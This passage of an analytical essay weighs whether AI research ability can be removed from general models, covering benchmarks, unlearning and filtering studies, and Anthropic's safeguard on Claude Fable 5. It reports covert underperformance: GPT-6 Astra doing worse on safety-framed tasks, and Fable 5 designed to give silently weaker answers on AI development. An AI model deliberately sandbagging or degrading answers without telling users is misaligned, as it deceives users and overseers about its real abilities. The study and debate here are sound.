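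Anthropic used these figures to help judge whether Mythos 5 had crossed the company's AI research threshold, which partly concerns a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If AI help were compounding, each new model should be further above the old trend than the last. Mythos 5 was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been, so Anthropic concluded that progress had jumped once and had not accelerated further. METR later found faster progress using the same index, but with newer models included.

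Here the index measures the results of a company's research, which would also improve if the company hired more people or bought more chips. Anthropic's reliance on the index therefore doesn't imply that it equates general ability with research ability.

### Research tasks beside general scores

The June system card also reports tests that are closer to research. The table sets them beside the general scores of three models.

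| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Human effort, by Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score on Anthropic's index | Below Mythos Preview | 158.9 | 161.3 | |
| Kernel (a small program for an AI chip): speed-up | 372× | 399× | 431× | 300× equals 40 hours |
| Training a small language model: speed-up | 50.7× | 60.8× | 69.6× | Over 4× equals 4–8 hours |
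| Compiler: complex tests passed | 70.4% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90% equals 40 hours |
| Forecasting: error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.55 | 4.51 | Under 5.3 equals 40 hours |
| Controlling a four-legged robot: score | 24.7 | 30.9 | 29.5 | Over 12 equals 4 hours |

The three models rank in the same order on the general index and on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, robot control, Mythos Preview is slightly ahead of Mythos 5. Premise 1 predicts this pattern, but three models from one developer are weak evidence for it. The kernel and compiler tasks are also largely programming, so scores on them are likely to follow a general score. All three models passed Anthropic's top human thresholds on every task except the compiler, and the company no longer relies on these tasks to rule out dangerous research ability.

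Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit the pattern. In the training task, a model tries to make a small language model train faster. Opus 4.7 averaged a speed-up of 50.7 times, while its successor, Opus 4.8, averaged 32.6 times. Anthropic placed both on the same rising trend line for general ability, so the newer model's general score was presumably at least as high. According to the transcripts, Opus 4.8 typically made one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result sufficient and stopped. Its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

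Anthropic averaged about 30 attempts per model on identical processors, so chance and hardware are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Earlier runs used a mix of processors, and Opus 4.7's published speed-up from that period was only 34.8 times. Comparisons of research scores from different laboratories could contain errors of that size.

Two models can therefore have similar general ability and quite different research scores. But a regulator could do little with this difference, because it seems to come from Opus 4.8's habit of stopping early. If the model can do the work, a user might recover much of the lost score by telling it to keep going.

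### Isolating research judgment with TasteVal

Anthropic's tasks mix coding with research judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but it can't write or run code. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the experiment's code and reports the numbers without interpreting them. An automated monitor rejects any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself.

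The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

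The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time an expert used to reach their final score divided by the chip time the model needed to match it. If the expert used 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average among 20 models, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Its final results were only about 1.14 times as good as theirs, so its advantage was mostly in using less chip time to reach similar results.

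Splitting the work doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it acted only as the researcher.

But the benchmark covers a narrow part of research judgment, because Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem and the researcher gets a quick, reliable score for every attempt. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no genuinely new components in them or in the human experts' submissions.

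### Whether TasteVal follows general ability

The table gives results for some of the models, with the best expert attempts counted as 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
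| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |

The ranking follows general ability closely. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the logarithm of the multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, one straight line explained 85% of the variance (a correlation of about 0.92). Separate lines for the models before and after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 explained 95%. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, but a statistical test supported splitting the models this way.

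There are exceptions. GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.2, although their intervals overlap. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had the same multiplier, but GPT-5's final results were clearly better. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on this test but did worse on Anthropic's training task. By Kearns's standard, this disagreement between two research tests counts against treating AI research as a separate ability, though a single pair of models is limited evidence.

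Some parts of research judgment may also develop faster than others. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and *TASTE* estimates human agreement at 77%. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had an estimated multiplier above the expert baseline on TasteVal. Models may therefore be better at choosing the next experiment than at choosing a project. But the two tests define success differently, since TasteVal scores the results of running the experiment, while TASTE scores agreement with researchers, who may be wrong.

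How steeply research scores rise with general scores matters to a ban as much as how closely the two track each other. Up to GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch index. Beyond it, the multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points, or about every three months. A cap that kept models 4.6 points below the frontier would therefore halve their efficiency at choosing experiments while setting general progress back about three months, even if nobody could separate the two abilities.

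This is the best case for a cap that the TasteVal results offer, but it weakens over time, because a fixed cap would sacrifice more general ability every month that the technology could have advanced. The slope also comes from small experiments on a single chip, and the capped models would still speed up research by writing code.

### What the correlations leave open

If general and research scores had a correlation of 0.9, general scores would explain 81% of the variance in research scores (0.9 squared) and leave 19% unexplained. Among models with identical general scores, the standard deviation of research scores would still be 44% as large as among all models, since the square root of 0.19 is 0.44.

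A regulator would mostly compare frontier models with one another, and the variance that general ability doesn't explain matters more in that comparison. If frontier models' general scores vary half as much as those of all models, and the relationship is otherwise unchanged, the correlation among frontier models is only about 0.72, and general ability explains about half of the variance in their research scores. The wide intervals in the TasteVal table suggest that some of the remaining variance is measurement error, so not all of it is evidence that research ability can be separated from general ability.

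The models are also too alike to show whether research ability can be separated from general ability. Developers train them on overlapping internet text, use similar designs, and tune them for many of the same benchmarks. Nobody built any of the models in these tables to be strong in general but weak at research, so the absence of such a model is no evidence that one is impossible.

This limitation affects the premises differently. Premise 4, that a cap on research-capable models would also exclude frontier models, is only about the models that exist when the cap takes effect, so a high correlation among those models is enough to support it. In October 2026, a cap at the level of TasteVal's human experts would have excluded Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, going by their central estimates. These were among the most capable general models on sale.

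Premise 3 is that no known method removes research ability while keeping coding and reasoning ability. Even a high correlation between research and general scores across existing models can't establish this. Testing it requires trying to make a model worse at research and then measuring how much coding and reasoning ability it loses.

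## Experiments that add or remove abilities

Two kinds of experiment bear on premise 3. Researchers can train a model on one subject and see which other abilities improve, or remove an ability and see what else the model loses.

### The abilities that coding relies on

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaged small models on purpose to find out which abilities each benchmark relies on. They chose ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, spatial reasoning and recall of facts, and prepared 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then estimated how much an ability depended on each of the model's weights, by multiplying the weight by the rate at which the model's error changed with it. Finally, they set the top 1% of weights for that ability to zero, ran ordinary benchmarks again and calculated the damage:

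impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 77.3% on the school arithmetic test GSM8K, and 74.2% without its top weights for quantitative reasoning. Guessing would score 0% on this test, so the impact is the 3.1-point drop divided by 77.3, or 0.04.

Of the ten benchmarks, the two programming tests were affected most by removing weights, and one of them relied on almost every ability. This is expected under premise 1, since a programmer has to understand a request, follow rules and keep track of the order of events. But a single wrong character can make a program fail, so general damage to a model may lower its programming scores more than its multiple-choice scores. The ability labels on the weights are also imprecise, since removing the weights labeled for recalling a passage hurt arithmetic slightly more than removing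 those labeled for quantitative reasoning.

Premise 3 also requires that other abilities depend on coding. Otherwise, even if coding relies on many other abilities, a developer might be able to remove it without damaging them.

Some evidence suggests that coding ability can change without much change in other abilities. Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, fine-tuned Microsoft's small model Phi-2 on 25,000 programming problems with worked reasoning. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 45.7% to 56.1%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to each changed by less than half a point. However, the fine-tuning left most of the model's weights frozen, so it may mainly have made Phi-2 better at using knowledge it already contained. Removing a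 skill without affecting others is also harder than improving one without affecting others.

### What training on code does to reasoning

Developers have long suspected that training on code improves models' reasoning. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion weights and some code in its training data reasoned better than one with 13 billion weights trained only on ordinary language. Most of the test tasks were unrelated to code. Other early results were mixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites one study in which code helped models keep track of objects in a story, and another that found no benefit on tasks inspired by cognitive psychology.

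Comparisons of finished models are less useful. *Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) found that the older coding model CodeLlama-34B beat the best general models by 5 to 12 points on knowledge and reasoning tests. But CodeLlama-34B had more than four times as many weights as those models, which could explain the whole difference.

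Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful experiment, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They conclude that text mixing code with explanation, such as a worked problem in finance, probably explains much of the gain in reasoning that earlier studies attributed to code. They trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments), with and without standalone programs. When they removed the programs, they used more of all the other data, including the mixed text, to fill the gap. Including the programs made the models much better at programming but lowered their mathematics scores by 14% overall.

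Every model read the same number of tokens, so some of that 14% comes from having less room for other material. The result still counts against a simple version of entanglement, in which removing code must damage reasoning. A developer could leave out standalone programs and get a model that programs badly but does mathematics at least as well as one trained on them. Hardly anyone would buy such a model, so a useful research-only ban has to remove research ability while preserving programming ability, which none of these studies tried to do.

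### Transfer from reinforcement learning

After this first stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. A developer might hope to limit a skill by leaving it out of this stage.

Leaving programming problems out of reinforcement learning would probably not stop a model from getting better at programming. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion weights on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, which included almost no programming. The model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on ordinary chat requests instead raised it to 82.3%. Gains in mathematics were also similar with either material, and 1,000 problems were enough to produce most of them. The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned to program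 from its original training data, and almost any reinforcement learning brought the skill out.

Other skills transfer much less. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of the same model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The mathematics score rose by 18 to 26 points in every case. But the score on logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth reached 98% only after training on such problems; after mathematics training, it was 30%. They suggest that the model's original training data contained plenty of mathematics but few such logic problems.

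Of the findings in the transfer studies, this one gives the most reason to think research ability could be separated from general ability. Research judgment might resemble those logic problems, because published papers report the experiments that worked and include little about how researchers chose them or gave up on others. If so, a model might need practice on research tasks to become good at choosing experiments, and a regulator could forbid that practice. The rapid rise in TasteVal scores doesn't show whether models need such practice, because developers seldom disclose which research tasks they train on.

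A regulator couldn't judge a model's research ability from the list of its training tasks alone, and would have to test each finished model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both families improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models that learned to pick the best of several mathematics solutions also became better at picking code, but training on code helped little with mathematics.

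### Low scores and missing abilities

Cheng and colleagues also found that the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before the training and 2.66 afterwards. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each approach, so an approach can become rare without disappearing.

This matters because a user can ask more than once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

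1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a developer lowers a model's success rate on a research task from 50% to 1%. The ability seems to be gone if the model tries the task once, but the model still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Many AI experiments produce a score automatically, so the user can easily find the attempt that worked.

A model may also perform worse on one subject without being less capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items on coding tasks framed as capabilities research, and about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research.

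### How developers try to remove an ability

Developers have four main ways to prevent or remove an ability. They can filter the training data, retrain a finished model to forget the unwanted material, delete parts of the finished model, or confine the material to one part of the model during training.

**Filtering** keeps chosen material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep models with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology relevant to weapons. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The stricter version of the filter removed any document with two or more of these words, about 8% of all documents. In the milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

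The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they couldn't see a list of possible answers, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted for 10,000 steps. Methods applied after training had failed in less than a tenth as many steps.

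**Unlearning** trains a finished model to do badly on unwanted material and as well as before on everything else. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads the unwanted material. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it, so a customer could restore the knowledge by accident.

Unlearning has a stricter definition that makes separating abilities harder. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term's overuse, defines an unlearned model as one indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. If the data also helped to build another ability, true unlearning must remove that ability too. Suppose reading machine-learning papers made a model better at statistics. Completely removing the papers' influence would make the model worse at statistics, so a method that preserved this skill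 would only be suppressing the rest of what the model learned from them.

**Selective pruning** deletes parts of a finished model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried it on coding, which makes theirs the closest of these experiments to the question of AI research. They gave each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, a score:

score = importance for code / (importance for other text + a small constant)

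A neuron's importance score was usually its average activity, ignoring sign. The researchers deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores before deleting more, because other parts of a network can take over a lost function.

In the largest model tested from Meta's OPT family, with 6.7 billion weights, a 35% fall in accuracy on code came with a 5% fall on other text, and an 80% fall on code came with a 20% fall on other text. Accuracy means predicting the next token, which is much easier than writing a working program, so even the 35% fall might make the model useless for programming. The method clearly affected code more than other text, but no company would willingly give up a fifth of its model's general accuracy.

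In a second, more relevant test, Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, and found this harder than separating code from general text. AI research code would probably be harder still to isolate, because it is mostly Python and looks much like the code of other scientists and engineers.

**Gradient masking** works during training. A gradient tells the training program how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's error. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to put biology in a small reserved part of a model trained on English Wikipedia:

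1. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, they set the gradients for all other weights to zero, so that only the reserved part learned from it.
3. When it read some of the articles on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest learned to work alone.
4. The remaining articles, which might have contained some unlabelled biology, updated the whole model.
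5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Step 4 should give this method an advantage over filtering, because any filter misses some documents. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. Once those weights had begun to specialise, more of the learning from Spanish text took place in them.

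The Wikipedia model lost more knowledge of biology than the filtered models did, and it kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than a strictly filtered model. Training it to a given level of general knowledge took about 5% more computing power. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to restore biology | Biology text needed |
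|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much fine-tuning after masking or strict filtering as after unlearning. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). A model needed two-thirds as much text to recover the subject after masking or strict filtering, so it was almost learning it from scratch, but it needed only a tenth as much after unlearning.

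The model had only 254 million weights, far too few to do useful research. Shilov and colleagues measured how well it predicted biology text but didn't test whether it could do a biologist's work.

### Why success with biology may not carry over

Models learn biology and AI research from different parts of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small subset of documents. A model is unlikely to work out from texts on cookery or law which mutations let a virus spread through the air, so removing a few thousand papers can keep it from learning this. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with toxic language, where filtered models from other studies were no more reliably resistant to attack than unfiltered ones.

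AI research uses some precise facts that a model can look up, such as the learning rate that suits a certain design, but a large part of it is skill that applies across subjects. In the earlier example, a team tested whether removing near-duplicate documents would save computing power. A model could learn to set up a fair comparison for that project from papers on crop trials, and to find bugs from discussions of payroll software. Deleting every machine-learning paper from the training data would leave both skills in place.

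To remove the skills as well, a developer would have to filter far more. Code alone typically makes up 10–30% of the training data for general models, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the developer would also have to filter out material on statistics and scientific method. Filters are also imprecise. Shilov and colleagues report that when O'Brien's team used a setting that caught 98% of hazardous biology material, only 44% of what they flagged was actually hazardous. A filter for material that teaches research judgment would probably do worse, because people would disagree about what to include.

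The same difficulty affects unlearning. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) is about removing models' knowledge of outdated programming interfaces. It argues that the choice of examples to forget determines what a method should remove and whether anyone can properly test that method. An engineer can list exactly which interfaces are outdated, but nobody has a comparable list for research judgment.

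Gradient masking may help here because it doesn't need a label on every document. Shilov and colleagues also found that less unlabelled material leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But they measured this with Spanish and English, which share few words. Debugging a training run and debugging a website use many of the same steps, so the rest of the network would probably learn them anyway.

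### Removing only what is specific to AI

A supporter of separation could accept all this and propose that developers leave general skills alone and remove only knowledge specific to AI, such as recipes for training large models, methods of splitting a training run across thousands of chips, and techniques for writing fast kernels. This material is in identifiable papers, manuals and code, much like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. A model without it would make beginners' mistakes and repeat experiments that others had already published.

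The weakness of filtering is that a capable model could quickly get the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a layperson could answer easily with the right abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model that can read a million tokens at once has room for about 65 research papers of 15,000 tokens each, enough to cover the main methods in a narrow area such as filtering training data. The user would have to supply the papers again for each new session, but software can automate this.

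However, this test overstates how easily a model could catch up on research. Each abstract contained the answer, so the model only had to find it. Writing a fast kernel for an unfamiliar chip requires combining many parts of a manual, and no paper fully explains how to tell a failing training run from a noisy one. A filtered model would probably recover published methods within minutes but gain practical experience much more slowly.

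O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking could also stop a model from using a passage in its prompt. No defence they tried worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. For AI research, even a defence that worked would have a drawback, because a model that couldn't use machine-learning papers couldn't help a hospital build a system to read scans, or help a student through a data science course.

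Fine-tuning would restore the knowledge more permanently. The attempts by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, a trivial expense for an AI company. The researchers suggest that good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers, since the biology dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. That obstacle hardly exists for AI research, because machine-learning papers and training programs are free to download.

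The Wikipedia experiment allows a rough estimate of what it would cost to restore the removed knowledge. If relearning a subject takes about two-thirds as much text as learning it did, and AI-specific material made up 1% of a model's training data, restoring that knowledge would cost about 0.7% as much as the original training run. For a $1 billion run, that is $7 million. This is a large extrapolation from a tiny model, and a bigger model might relearn faster. The estimate suggests that removal could hold back a university group or a small company with a copy of the weights, but would barely delay a frontier company, which also has its own records of past experiments.

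### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have removed machine-learning research ability from a model and measured what else the model lost. Premise 3 is therefore true as worded, since no known method removes only that ability. But it is true for lack of attempts, which is much weaker evidence of entanglement than repeated serious attempts that failed.

A good experiment would train several models from one large dataset, including one trained on all of it. Others would be trained with filtering or gradient masking aimed at AI research. Another would be trained with an equal amount of randomly chosen technical text removed, to show how much damage comes simply from having less data. The last group would be ordinary models trained with less computing power.

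All of them would then take the same tests.

| Test set | Example tasks | Result that would favour separation |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: AI research | Choose the next experiment, diagnose a failed training run, speed up a training program | Large fall |
| Retained: similar work elsewhere | Plan a drug trial, debug a database, speed up a weather simulation | Almost no change |
| Retained: general ability | Software, mathematics, science, legal analysis | Almost no change |
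| Removed, with help | The AI research tasks again, with relevant papers and manuals supplied | Scores stay low |
| Removed, after fine-tuning | The AI research tasks again, after increasing amounts of training on AI papers and code | Recovery costs nearly as much as learning from scratch |

The second row matters most because a model could keep its scores in law and school mathematics while losing the ability to plan any experiment, and only tests of similar work in other fields would reveal that loss. The tasks should be unpublished, and testers should allow many attempts and tell the model to keep going when it stops early. Otherwise they might mistake reluctance for inability, as they easily could have with Claude Opus 4.8.

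The masked model should be compared with ordinary weaker models. Training a worse model also lowers research ability, so removal is only worthwhile if it reduces general ability by less. Suppose the full model has a TasteVal multiplier of 1.6, and masking halves it twice, to 0.4. Among recent models, each halving went with a drop of 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so an ordinary model that weak at choosing experiments would score about 9 points lower. If the masked model lost only one point, the strong version of the objection would be false. Masking would have achieved no more than a general cap could if the model lost nine. The last two rows of the table would test part of the weak version, that removal is easy to undo.

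Cost is the main obstacle. A model has to be fairly good at research before anyone can measure a loss of research ability, so the small models used in the biology experiments would be too weak. Few organizations besides the frontier companies can afford to train several near-frontier models from scratch, and those companies have little commercial reason to do it. A government considering a research-only ban could fund the training or require it.

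A cheaper version would take an existing model with public weights and use reinforcement learning to train one copy on AI research tasks and another on equally difficult work in other fields. If the second copy became just as good at AI research as the first, forbidding practice on research tasks would be pointless. If it fell well behind, the rule would be worth testing on larger models.

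## Claude Fable 5 and the attempt to block one kind of research

Anthropic left Claude Fable 5's research ability in place and blocked some uses of it, which is much easier than training a model without that ability. The first version of the block, in June 2026, lasted about two days before protests led the company to change it.

### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with new safeguards on four subjects. Three were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a safety classifier (a separate automated check) flagged a request on one of these three, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

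The fourth subject was the development of frontier language models. Anthropic gave three examples: building the pipelines for pretraining (a model's first and largest stage of training), building the software that spreads training across many chips, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without the user knowing.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in a short passage of a 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage's list of possible methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training only a small set of weights. The company estimated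 that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. First, it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, although it was unsure how severe that risk was. Second, its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical block would work even against developers willing to break those terms.

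Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). According to the statement, users can probe a visible safeguard, so a developer needs time to make it robust. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

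Secrecy makes some sense, because users who see every refusal can keep rewording a request until it gets through. If they get a mediocre answer instead, they can't easily tell whether a filter or the model's own limits caused it. But honest users can't tell either, so they couldn't have reported false alarms, and Anthropic would have lost the complaints it needed to correct the filter.

### The reversal and the later rule

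Anthropic announced the change late on June 10, according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other three areas. Software connecting directly to Claude would receive a refusal and a reason. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers.

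Anthropic kept the restriction and extended it to newer models. Its page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* contains the current rule, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the cheaper Opus models.

| | June 9, 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the safeguard | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 5.5 |
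| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, chip design | The same | Distributed training, chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
| Response to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | A weaker answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8 | An answer from Opus 5 |
| Notice to the user | No | Yes | Yes |

Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but Anthropic has never published a complete list, so it may still block them. Anthropic also doesn't define a "non-standard" chip. Writing kernels is one of the tasks Anthropic uses to measure its models' research ability, so the rule now explicitly covers part of what the company counts as AI research.

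The restriction applies only to Anthropic's customers. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's. If OpenAI and Google put no similar filter on their best models, a blocked customer can use one of those instead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, chose experiments about as efficiently as Fable 5.1 on TasteVal.

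### The objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected first to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier as it had for biology. Two days later, Anthropic switched to a visible classifier. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

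Lambert also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, warning that the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic's concern about weaker safeguards elsewhere is a real answer to this suspicion, but the rule doesn't closely match that concern. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, defines the restricted category as requests that could help develop competing AI models. The definition makes no exception for a rival whose safeguards are as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic runs programs that give vetted organizations fuller access for cybersecurity and biology, but its help pages mention none for AI development.

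Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would still advance, and Anthropic's power over others would grow. Making the safeguard visible doesn't answer his objection. Anthropic could reply that the world is safer with fewer developers moving at full speed, if those few are careful. Even then, its rule does not slow the leader. In November, five months after the safeguard took effect, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

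Safety researchers complained, more practically, that they couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered their work. Someone who studies how training makes a model deceptive, for example, uses much of the same code as someone who builds models to sell. Understanding AI reports that critics also expected the hidden safeguard to interfere with academic benchmarking. If Fable 5 had done badly on a test of AI development, an outside evaluator could not have known whether it lacked the skill or the safeguard was limiting it.

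The notices largely solve the evaluators' problem, because they show which results came from another model. The boundary of the restricted category is still vague, and a researcher has to send a request to find out whether it will trigger the classifiers. Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it also warns developers that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them.

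Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hurt people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Few of these researchers design AI chips or spread a training run across thousands of processors, so the safeguard on AI development would seldom affect them. Anthropic's biology filter is a far bigger obstacle because it covers a large fraction of questions with both helpful and harmful uses, including drug design. Anthropic currently advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

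The rule on AI development has little effect on most customers because it covers a narrow set of tasks. If Anthropic filtered AI research as broadly as it filters biology, Fable would probably be unsuitable for professional machine learning too.

### How many flags would be wrong

When the targeted requests are very rare, even an accurate classifier can make more false alarms than correct detections. The illustrative example below uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.03% of requests are targeted, but the classifier's accuracy is invented. Out of 10 million requests, 3,000 are for help with frontier development. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other requests.

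| | Targeted requests | Other requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,850 | 9,997 | 12,847 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,987,003 | 9,987,153 |
| Total | 3,000 | 9,997,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 2,850 of the 12,847 flags, or 22%, are correct. In general:

share of flags that are correct = *b* · *c* / (*b* · *c* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

Here *b* is the share of requests that are targeted (the base rate), *c* is the share of those the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other requests it wrongly flags. *f* would have to fall from 0.1% to just under 0.03% for half the flags to be correct.

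With the same numbers, 999 out of every 1,000 harmless requests go through, so an ordinary user rarely sees a false alarm. In June, Anthropic promised in an earlier version of *Refusals and fallback* not to charge for a refusal that came before any output. It now charges for such refusals in biology, AI development and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, saying that it had measured low volumes of false alarms in those areas as of September 2026. The volume could be low even if most flags were wrong.

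If Anthropic's estimate was right, the hidden safeguard must have been more precise than the invented classifier in the example. Anthropic forecast that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of all traffic, including any mistakes, while the example classifier flags about 0.13%. But that forecast was for the hidden version, and Anthropic warned that the visible one might make more mistakes. Anthropic's revised description of the safeguard gives no percentage.

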